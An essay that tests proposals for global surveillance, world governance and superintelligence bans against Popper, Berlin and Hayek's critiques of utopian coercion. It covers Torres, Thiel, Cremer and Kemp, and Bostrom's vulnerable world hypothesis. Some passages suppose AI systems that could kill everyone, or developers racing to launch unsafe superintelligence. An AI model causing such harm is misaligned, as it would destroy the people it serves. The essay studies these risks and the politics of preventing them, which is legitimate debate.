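# Global surveillance and preventive control against AI risk: is it utopian coercion?

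## What Popper, Berlin and Hayek objected to in utopian politics

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity have proposed, or at least explored, drastic ways to prevent it: global surveillance, a world government, a decisive act by a single AI project, or an enforced ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Can preventing such a catastrophe justify control on that scale, or do these plans repeat the mistake that led earlier utopian movements to tyranny?

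The case against utopian politics owes much to three twentieth-century writers who were thinking of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science, and Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an economist, both came from Vienna. Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, had lived through the Russian Revolution as a child in Petrograd. They agreed on much but argued from different premises, so a reply that works against one of them may not work against the others.

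### From a fixed end to violence

Popper wrote his main political book, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), while teaching in New Zealand and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, counted it as part of his "war effort". He gave the most compact version of the argument in *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture in Brussels in June 1947.

Popper begins with reasoning that most people would accept without noticing where it leads. An action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to reach some end, so political action is rational only relative to an end. Before acting, then, we ought to settle what the ideal state looks like and then work out how to reach it. Popper calls this view Utopianism, a name that covers any politics that requires a blueprint of the final state and a plan of the historical path to it, whatever the blueprint contains.

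Science cannot determine which ends to pursue. A scientist cannot learn from physics whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. Popper still sees some use in arguing about ends, and acknowledges that he is doing so himself, but he claims that nobody can establish an aim by purely rational means. Some disagreements about the ideal society will therefore survive any amount of discussion and will partly resemble religious differences.

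The utopian method cannot start until somebody has fixed the goal, and argument cannot reliably settle what that goal should be. People will still hold rival ideals after the debate, so the planner must "win over, or else crush" them.

This gets worse when the ideal society is generations away. The plan needs the same aim throughout, so the planner has a reason to stamp out even the memory of the alternatives. But the plan is meant to change society, and people's ideas change along with it, so a goal that looked attractive at the outset may look less so halfway there. If people then choose a different goal, the steps already taken may lead away from it, and all the sacrifices will have been for nothing. The planner can keep the goal fixed only by using propaganda, suppressing criticism and destroying opposition. Since nobody may question the plan, everybody must also affirm the wisdom of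 the planners, who in Popper's phrase have to become "omniscient as well as omnipotent".

Popper's argument does not depend on planners having bad motives, so good intentions do not remove the danger. But disagreement leads to suppression only if one plan covers a whole society and nobody can opt out. A religious commune may have a very detailed picture of the good life and no need to crush its neighbors. Popper is also describing what the method demands of someone who follows it consistently, and real politicians with utopian manifestos often compromise or accept electoral defeat. His argument identifies a pressure towards violence, and the strength of that pressure depends on the institutions around the planner.

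### Utopian and piecemeal engineering

Popper thought governments could reform society, and chapter 9 of *The Open Society* contrasts two ways of doing so. He calls it utopian engineering to remake a whole society according to a fixed picture of its ideal final state. His leading example is Plato's *Republic*, whose philosopher-rulers must start from scratch by sending everyone over the age of ten out of the city and raising the remaining children afresh. Piecemeal engineering means limited reforms against specific evils, whose results people can check and undo. For example, if an unemployment insurance scheme works badly, a legislature can see that it does and amend it.

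Popper prefers piecemeal reform largely because people can learn from it. A reform that alters one institution leaves the rest in place for comparison, whereas after a total reconstruction nobody can tell which change produced which effect. Rebuilding a society also brings hardship to many people for a long time, so the utopian engineer has to get used to ignoring protests, and he silences reasonable objections along with unreasonable ones. Since those protests are his evidence, a well-meaning dictator cannot find out whether his measures do what he intended.

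A political goal can be ambitious without being utopian. Popper says in the 1947 lecture that he has nothing against political ideals as such, and points out that people once thought it impossible for workable and untyrannical institutions to suppress crime. He even thought an international police force could succeed. His rule of thumb for telling acceptable reforms from utopian blueprints is to work against concrete evils rather than for abstract goods. This rule rests on what is now known as Popper's asymmetry, the claim that relieving suffering has a moral urgency that increasing happiness lacks.

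A policy therefore faces two tests, whether it targets a definite evil and whether people can check and reverse its means. The tests give the same result for Popper's own examples, a minimum income and a hospital. They give different results when the evil is definite but the proposed remedy is sweeping and hard to reverse. Popper had an evil of roughly that size in mind. He opened the lecture by granting that the new weapons might destroy civilization, perhaps within the first decade after the war, and in a later note he changed only "first" to "second". He hoped to bring violence under the control of reason through national and international institutions that could tell aggression from resistance to it. He did not say what should follow if such institutions had to be very intrusive to work.

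### Values that cannot all be had together

If everybody came to share one picture of the ideal society, Popper's planner would have nobody to crush, at least for a while. Isaiah Berlin would still object, because in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he denied that any such ideal exists.

Berlin traces the utopian faith to three assumptions he finds in Western thought from Plato onwards: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and the true answers all fit together into a single whole. He came to doubt the third assumption through reading Machiavelli. Machiavelli set the virtues of a strong pagan republic, such as courage and the readiness to seize and use power, beside Christian humility, and offered no way to combine them. Berlin also took from Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder, who studied culture in the eighteenth century, the idea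 that whole societies have lived by ends that an outsider can understand and even admire but cannot rank against his own.

The same collisions occur within a single society and a single life. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak in their power, so liberty must sometimes give way to equality. Strict justice leaves no room for mercy. Berlin thought these conflicts follow from what the values are. In a world without them, "justice" and "liberty" would mean something else, so the idea of a perfect state in which all good things coexist is incoherent as well as out of reach. He insisted that this was not relativism, because the values are real and people from different cultures can recognize one another's, even though nobody can have them all in full at once.

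Berlin explains how belief in a final harmony can lead decent people to accept mass killing. If such a harmony would make all of humanity happy for ever, its value is unlimited and outweighs any finite number of deaths. Comparing the harm with the benefit therefore no longer restrains anyone, and a person who hesitates looks sentimental. In Berlin's image, no number of broken eggs is too many for such an omelette. He attributes this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao.

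Berlin's answer draws on Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian essayist. He argues that only the sacrifice is certain. The eggs get broken and the habit of breaking them grows, but nobody ever sees the omelette. Berlin instead recommends trade-offs and an uneasy balance that needs constant repair, though he concedes that this makes a rather dull rallying cry.

These are two separate arguments, and one applies more widely than the other. The argument about colliding values applies to people who believe in a final harmony. It has little force against someone who expects no harmony and only wants humanity to survive. But that person may also give their goal almost unlimited value, and then they too face Herzen's question of how sure anyone is of the benefit when people are already making sacrifices for it.

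### What a single plan requires

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) reached a similar conclusion through a more practical argument. He criticized central economic planning, in both its socialist and fascist forms, by asking what a government would have to know and decide to carry it out.

Anyone who directs all of a society's resources by one plan must rank everyone's needs, completely enough to settle every choice. Hayek calls such a ranking a complete ethical code, and no such code exists. People in a free society have never had to agree on whether more milk for children matters more than better wages for farm workers, so they have no common view on it. No single person could construct such a code either, because anyone can grasp only a small part of what millions of others need.

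Voters may well agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on which one. Hayek compares them to people who commit themselves to travel together without settling where, and who may end up on a journey that most of them do not want. The same difficulty paralyzes a parliament. If three members each have a plan, and each prefers his own plan to none but no plan to either of the other two, then every plan loses to no plan by two votes to one, even though all three favor planning. Voting clause by clause does not help, because the parts of a plan have to fit together. Parliament comes to look unable to decide anything, and the demand grows to hand the matter over to experts, who must then impose their own order of preference because nobody has given them another.

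Hayek also argues that planning conflicts with the Rule of Law. Under the Rule of Law, as he defines it, rules fixed and announced beforehand bind the government in everything it does, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers and arrange their lives accordingly. He compares such rules to a highway code, and planning to telling people where to drive. A planner cannot keep to rules fixed in advance, because decisions such as how many pigs farmers should raise this year or which coal mines should stay open depend on the circumstances of the moment and on whose interests the official thinks more important. Passing a statute does not solve this, since a law that permits a board to do as it pleases makes everything the board does legal but leaves its power just as arbitrary. Hayek observes that Hitler may have obtained his unlimited powers by strictly constitutional means.

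The tenth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, "Why the Worst Get on Top", adds an argument about who serves such a regime. A leader who needs a large and uniform following will find it most easily among docile or credulous people, and will hold it together with hatred of a common enemy. Once the regime is in power, people with scruples refuse its cruel work or do it badly, so those willing to do it get promoted. This goes beyond the saying that power corrupts, because it can happen without anyone's character getting worse. Since the selection depends on the work, the argument suggests that the effect should be much stronger in a secret police than in an office that inspects factories.

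Hayek's warning about state control has not held up well on its broadest reading. He wrote that once the state controls more than a certain share of resources, it indirectly controls almost everything, and he gave the example of Germany in 1928, where public authorities directed 53 percent of national income. French public spending has exceeded half of national output for some thirty years, and the French still vote their governments out. The warning holds up better when read more narrowly, as an objection to state discretion over people's particular ends. A state that pays pensions under general rules is not deciding what each factory makes, and Hayek himself supported a guaranteed minimum, social insurance, and communal action against floods and earthquakes.

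Hayek also noticed a case that his argument about the lack of agreement does not cover. A general in a campaign has one supreme goal, which he need not balance against others, and he has limited means and limited time. The economic planner has none of these limits. A program against one agreed danger would resemble the general's task in its goal, but it would not necessarily be limited or temporary.

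### Ends, means and concentrated power

People who cite Popper, Berlin and Hayek tend to treat three different claims as one: that ends never justify means, that distant and uncertain ends do not justify terrible means, and that concentrated power corrupts whatever end it was meant to serve.

All three writers qualified the principle that ends never justify means. Popper wanted the threat of counter-violence to restrain those who answer arguments with bullets, and he insisted on distinguishing attack from defense. Berlin allowed that desperate situations may require extreme measures. Hayek came closest to an absolute position when he wrote that individualist ethics regards the maxim "the end justifies the means" as the denial of all morals, but he accepted coercion under general rules. He also held that a free society must not serve a single purpose, with an exception only for war and other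 temporary disasters. In such times, he argued, subordinating almost everything to the immediate need may be necessary to keep freedom in the long run.

The claim about distant ends comes from Popper and Berlin, who meant somewhat different things by it. Berlin's version rests mostly on uncertainty, so better evidence could in principle answer it. Popper held that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and that neither a very high degree of promised happiness nor a very large number of beneficiaries improves the case for doing so. He argued that all generations pass and all have an equal right to be considered. A principle that sacrifices this generation to the next would also sacrifice the next to the one after. Even proof that the happy future was coming would not have changed his view. But his rule is about happiness, and it is much less clear what he would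 have said if future generations' existence were at stake.

The claim about power concerns what happens after the decision, so it can hold even when the end is close at hand and everybody shares it. Popper's reason was that a ruler who silences critics can no longer discover his errors. Hayek's reasons were that unscrupulous people are selected for power and that nothing limits what they do with it. He added that electing a government is not a safeguard in itself, because it is "not the source but the limitation of power" that keeps power from being arbitrary. Anyone defending drastic measures against a catastrophe therefore has two separate burdens of proof. Showing that the danger is near and probable does much to answer the worry about distant ends, but it doesn't show that the authority set up to meet the danger will stay honest or ever disband.

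### Five features of utopian coercion

None of the three drew up a checklist. Taken together, though, their arguments pick out five features of utopian coercion:

- an end fixed in advance, which nobody may revise along the way (Popper);
- an end that argument cannot settle, because people rank values differently or because the values themselves collide (all three);
- present people sacrificed for distant gains (Popper and Berlin);
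- power that must silence dissent in order to keep the plan on course (Popper and Hayek);
- mistakes that cannot be found or undone, since the measures change too much at once and the people who would report the damage cannot speak (chiefly Popper).

A policy may have some of these features and not others, and most of them come in degrees. A democracy that conscripts its young men to repel an invasion demands an enormous sacrifice from people now living, and it will probably censor the newspapers too. But nearly all its citizens want the invaders gone, they can see whether that has happened, and they expect the censorship to end when it does.

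## The charge that AI safety would bring total control

Several critics from different political camps have turned arguments like these against the people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian on the left, thinks that visions of a vast future make atrocities easy to excuse. Peter Thiel, an investor who calls himself a classical liberal and a Christian, expects fear of the end of the world to bring about a world state. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in the field, object that a small and unusual group decides what the danger is and what everyone should do about it.

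### Torres and the arithmetic of a vast future

Torres spent about ten years in the movement they now attack and defended longtermism, roughly the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously, often more than our effects on people today. By the end of 2019, Torres had decided that longtermism was bad philosophy and could end in catastrophe if many people accepted it. They argued in a 2023 report carried by the Taipei Times that it is dangerous to combine the idea of a utopian future of nearly infinite value with a utilitarian way of thinking in which the ends can justify the means.

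For the first idea, Torres points to a 2013 paper by Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. Bostrom calculates expected value, an outcome's value multiplied by its probability, using more than one estimate of how large the future could be. The cautious estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds and gives 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. A bolder one includes both and gives 10⁵⁴ years of life, or about 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom then asks what a very small reduction in risk would be worth.

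| | Earth only | Space and digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future lives | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
| Chance that the estimate is right | no discount | 1 percent |
| Cut in risk | a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) | a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) |
| Expected lives gained | 10⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| Bostrom's own statement of the gain | a hundred times a million lives (10⁸) | a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰) |

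In the last column, Bostrom's wording understates his own figures by a factor of ten billion. The calculation can also be reversed to find how small a cut in risk would be worth a billion lives. The answer is one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point on the Earth-only estimate, and 10⁻⁴¹ of a percentage point on the bolder one, an effect too small for anyone ever to measure.

Bostrom was arguing about which good causes deserve priority, and he did not propose killing anyone. But the same multiplication could also justify killing people. Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar broadly sympathetic to longtermism, worried about this in his book *Here Be Dragons*, in a passage Torres quotes in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. Suppose the CIA tells the American president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity.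 Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's argument literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Even the cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives supports that decision, because one millionth of it is ten billion lives, and Germany has a little over 80 million people. If the president counted only the eight billion people now alive, the attack would save an expected 8,000 lives and the idea would be absurd. Häggström said it reminded him of the saying about omelettes and eggs, which Berlin had also used.

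A careful maximizer would probably not bomb Germany, since a nuclear attack might itself raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. This isn't very reassuring, because 80 million lives would then depend on a guess about tiny probabilities that nobody can check.

Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that estimates of this kind are inflated. They would be if, for example, humanity faced a one-in-five chance of extinction in every century. People who survived this century could then expect only about four more, so the future at stake would hold some forty billion lives, assuming today's population, instead of 10¹⁶. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about 400 lives, rather than Bostrom's hundred million. Someone can also accept the larger figures and still refuse to kill innocent people,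 just as a doctor can want to save as many patients as possible without taking organs from a healthy visitor. Torres's argument therefore needs the second idea as well as the first.

### Yudkowsky's deleted post and Sandberg's reply

Torres finds the second idea in statements by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level abilities in all areas, would most likely kill everyone under present conditions. He wanted states to enforce an international ban, with air strikes on data centers if necessary and even at some risk of nuclear war. Three days later someone asked him on Twitter how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors, with food, "to form a viable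 reproductive population". As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

Estimates of a viable population range from about 150 to 40,000 people, so on Torres's reading, Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die. Yudkowsky deleted the post because he feared that people would take it as a call for a nuclear first strike, which he said he had never meant. He has also denied calling for terrorism by individuals. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he accepts that a legal ban rests on force, but says this force is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided."

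In the post, Yudkowsky set an outer limit on what he would accept, and Torres overstates it by treating it as a proposal. Accepting that limit also doesn't require a belief in utopia, since anyone certain that AGI would kill everybody must prefer an outcome with survivors, whether or not they care about space travel. But Yudkowsky justified his limit by the chance of reaching the stars, which is the kind of reason Torres had warned about. Another of his answers is harder to reconcile with lawful force. Asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory in 2019, he put the chance that it had killed a few million people at roughly half, and said that if he could do it secretly he probably would "and then throw up a lot." The question was a hypothetical involving a time machine, so his answer is better evidence of how he reasons than of anything he might do.

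Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave the longtermist reply in FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*: "I have never encountered any longtermist who condones violence." He added that longtermists constantly debate the paradoxes of near-infinite value, while outsiders assume they have settled on the extreme position. He said that the search for social justice led to the Gulag, but that this is no reason to give up on justice, and that critics should look at what people believe and do.

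The evidence on conduct is thin and mixed. Torres reports that the minutes of an AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022 included suggestions such as "be Ted Kaczynski", after the American mail bomber, and killing all AI researchers. One of these suggestions ended in "lol", and Torres concedes that it is unclear how serious the participants were. Simon Knutsson, another critic, wrote in 2019 that people in these circles seemed unusually ready to think that killing could be right in various situations. His view is an impression, as is Sandberg's. Sandberg's answer also does not fully meet the charge, because Torres is asking what the reasoning would permit a true believer to do, and such a person may not have appeared yet.

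Torres's charge depends mainly on present people being sacrificed for distant gains. To apply it to a particular proposal for controlling AI, Torres would have to show that its supporters would drop the proposal if only people now living counted. Many would still support it. For someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 800 million deaths among people already born, without counting future generations.

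### Thiel and the promise of "peace and safety"

Thiel puts his argument in the language of biblical prophecy. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he discussed two stories from the start of the twentieth century, by the Russian mystic Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Thiel thinks neither writer could explain the takeover, since the Antichrist just gives hypnotic speeches and everybody submits. Thiel says an explanation has been easy to find since 1945, because people know that weapons could end the world. A would-be ruler can talk constantly about Armageddon and offer "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He argues that this offer would bring such a ruler far more power now than it would have in 1750.

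Most of the argument does not depend on the theology. The title of a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, *One World or None*, made world government sound like the only alternative to destruction. Thiel's phrase, "Antichrist or Armageddon", describes the same two outcomes but makes both sound terrible, and he prefers it because it encourages people to look for a third. He also thinks people play down the danger of a world state because it is supposed to solve the other dangers.

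Thiel argues that if nobody anywhere may program a dangerous AI system, somebody has to "monitor every keystroke everywhere." Bostrom has explored strong policing and global governance as protection against dangerous technology. Thiel reads him as also wanting to keep people's views from becoming too diverse, because unusual views lead some scientists to build things they shouldn't. Popper had made a similar point about planners who must keep a goal fixed. An American who dislikes California's taxes can move to Texas, but nobody could leave a world state, which Thiel compares to East Germany with no possibility of escape.

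In four lectures in 2025, Peter Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and counted Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. The libertarian magazine compared his reasoning to that of the economic historian Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) described how crises enlarge government.

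Thiel argues that fear can win consent for a world state, but decades of fear about nuclear weapons have not produced one. He may be right that a stronger fear would do more, but he offers no case where it has. He also argues that we should worry more about a world state because nobody worries about it. How often people discuss a danger is weak evidence of how large it is, and Sandberg lists stable totalitarianism alongside extinction among the outcomes that longtermists should prevent. The remark about keystrokes assumes that people can build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers. If building one takes a huge data center, inspectors would not need to monitor keystrokes.

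Thiel co-founded Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology, and the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist could use it. Thiel's business doesn't make him wrong about world government, but Palantir grew up under national governments, without a world state and without anyone trying to stop science. If the tools of total control can spread that way, opposing the people who fear AI does little to prevent such control. Thiel also accepts the reasoning from emergency that he attributes to the Antichrist when he takes the threat seriously himself. In the lectures he spoke approvingly of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and he praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s for acting as a rogue body outside the State Department.

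Thiel argues that a global power would have to silence dissent, and that nobody could undo its mistakes because no rival state would be left to show a better way. He grants that the new technologies are dangerous but says that giving them up would be more dangerous, since a society without growth turns nasty and then totalitarian. To make his case, he would have to show that limits on AI would stop growth in general, and that some third course would deal with the danger he admits.

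### Cremer and Kemp: who decides what counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live, and transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming enhanced or digital beings. When they wrote this critique, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

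Few people hold all these views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 percent of respondents were men. The field's main centers are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from a handful of technology billionaires. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that none of this makes the views false, but they worry about such a narrow group having special influence over a decision that affects everyone.

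Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. His definition puts a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. People who care more about equality or virtue than about technology might think such a future rather good. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, tried to avoid the problem in *The Precipice* (2020) by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can guard against a dystopia without first deciding what counts as one. They make an exception for extinction, which they think most people would agree to avoid.

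They connect this to power through the "Stomp Reflex", their term for governments' tendency to answer a threat by seizing emergency powers. Such powers are easier to justify when the fear is greater, and no fear is greater than that of extinction. They do not accuse their colleagues of wanting a dictatorship, but they observe that Marx did not want one either and Stalin still used his ideas.

Cremer and Kemp's main example was Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger. They wrote that the paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance". Some longtermists objected that this turned a conditional argument into a recommendation. Bostrom had said what would follow if the hypothesis were true, had not claimed to know that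 it was, and had written about how a despot could abuse such a system. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated the objection. In a note, they pointed out that Bostrom published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and presented the idea in a TED talk and on a popular podcast.

The text better supports Bostrom's defenders, because "argues for the need" leaves out an important condition. But according to the box, in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be running before anyone invents the dangerous technology. A government that accepted this would have to act while the hypothesis was still unproved, so in practice the condition protects people less than it seems to.

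The paper's reception became part of the dispute. Cremer wrote in the post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that the published text was version 28, and that some senior scholars had tried to stop it because they feared offending funders. EA stands for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement closely tied to longtermism. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. Other commenters thought the paper made claims without enough argument. If Cremer's account is right, it describes timidity in a small academic field, which is much milder than the suppression of opponents that Popper associated with utopian planners. The timidity still matters because this group advises governments about extinction, and its members need to hear about their mistakes.

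As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and other democratic checks on any drastic measure. They think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. That seems right, but frightened democracies do accept drastic measures. Cremer and Kemp's leading example of the Stomp Reflex is the USA PATRIOT Act, which an elected Congress passed within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. They could answer that an assembly with months to deliberate is different from a panicked legislature. Future generations, however, could not take part in such an assembly.

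This version of the charge is that a small group would fix in advance, for everyone else, a goal that argument cannot settle. It is therefore strongest against plans to secure a particular kind of future and weakest against plans that aim only to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp would have to show that the public, given time and good information, would reject the measures experts favor. If a representative assembly approved worldwide surveillance, their complaint about who decides would be much weaker, but Hayek's warning about unlimited power would still apply.

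### Where the critics part company

According to all three versions of the charge, the usual limits on what may be done to people stop working once the stakes are high enough. Bostrom is an example in all three. The charge can apply even if the planners mean well and the danger from AI is real.

But they disagree about what a safer course would look like. Thiel opposes people who want to stop technology, while Cremer and Kemp complain that the field is too reluctant to stop it. They ask why its leading texts rule out bans and moratoriums as unrealistic, leaving people to choose between building dangerous machines under surveillance and giving up on utopia. Their description was more accurate in 2021 than it has been since Yudkowsky's article. A treaty against building superintelligence would give them one of the options they said their colleagues had neglected, provided that citizens had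 a say in it. Thiel would see the same treaty as a step towards the world state, and Torres's objection would depend on how many deaths its supporters would risk to enforce it.

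## Bostrom's case for surveillance and stronger global governance

Most arguments about worldwide surveillance begin with Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in 2019, which is also Cremer and Kemp's main example. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do some harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and people cannot un-invent what they have invented.

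### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government that believed him could have banned nuclear physics, but it would have had to close university departments without saying why, and the banned students would have tried to work out the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody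 is left who can build a bomb.

From this he draws the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that continued technological progress will sooner or later give people powers that would very probably devastate civilization, unless the world first moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is the world's present one, has three parts:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a destructive act before they carry it out. No state can make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
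- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15 percent was nearly 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. So this argument does not depend on there being 10⁵² future lives. Someone who cares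 only about people now alive could accept all of it, and Torres's complaint about sacrificing them for a distant future barely applies to it.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the destruction comes about.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every country |
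| 2a | States or other powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive power | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear missiles first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | Everyone goes ahead in good faith with a technology that has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

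The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

Although the accidental kind sounds far-fetched, Bostrom gives a similar case from history. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. A decade earlier, their colleagues had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the earlier one.

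AI appears in only a few places in the paper, mainly as a tool that makes mass monitoring cheap. In a note, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. This belongs with the safe first strike, because the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. He doubts that watching private citizens would help in such cases. It could even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. His case for surveillance therefore applies to AI risk mainly where AI would let ordinary people kill on a large scale, for example by helping them design a pathogen.

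### Why policing and governance are left over

Bostrom reaches surveillance by elimination. He considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing the world more effectively. He argues that the first two can protect it only partially.

Giving up technological development altogether would require ending inventive activity everywhere, and Bostrom counts the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But he favors holding back particularly dangerous research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, while speeding up protective technologies. This policy, which he calls differential technological development, gains time but does not solve the problem if attack stays easier than defense.

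Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to devastate civilization, would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take, and he treats each tenfold step between one and many thousands as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only three-tenths of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. That removes a tenth of the risk if the uncertainty covers three steps, and a twentieth if it covers six.

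Ordinary selfishness is no easier to remove. Suppose a new technology let each user save 1 percent of their annual income, but ruined civilization once half the world had adopted it. Bostrom suspects that many people would. If people became twice as altruistic and resisted gains of up to 2 percent, the change would prevent disaster only if the gain was between 1 and 2 percent. Motives matter more when only a few states hold the weapons. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

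More specific countermeasures also have gaps. Secrets leak, or other people rediscover them. Nobody can control materials that are already everywhere, like glass and batteries, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing for individuals and global governance for states, and some dangers would require both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance of its citizens, or some equally reliable safeguard. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates.

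The argument by elimination works only if the aim is a general defense against whatever dangerous technology is invented. A government that expects a particular danger can look for a remedy specific to it. Bostrom suggests starting with such remedies, such as background checks in some laboratories and stricter rules for biotechnology suppliers, but warns that they cover only some cases.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

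Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers.

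Encryption would no longer keep messages private, because the cameras would see what people type and what is on their screens. This is very close to what Thiel warned about, a government that monitors every keystroke. Governments without such a system might resort to locking up anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A milder version of the surveillance system would put tags only on people who had already aroused suspicion.

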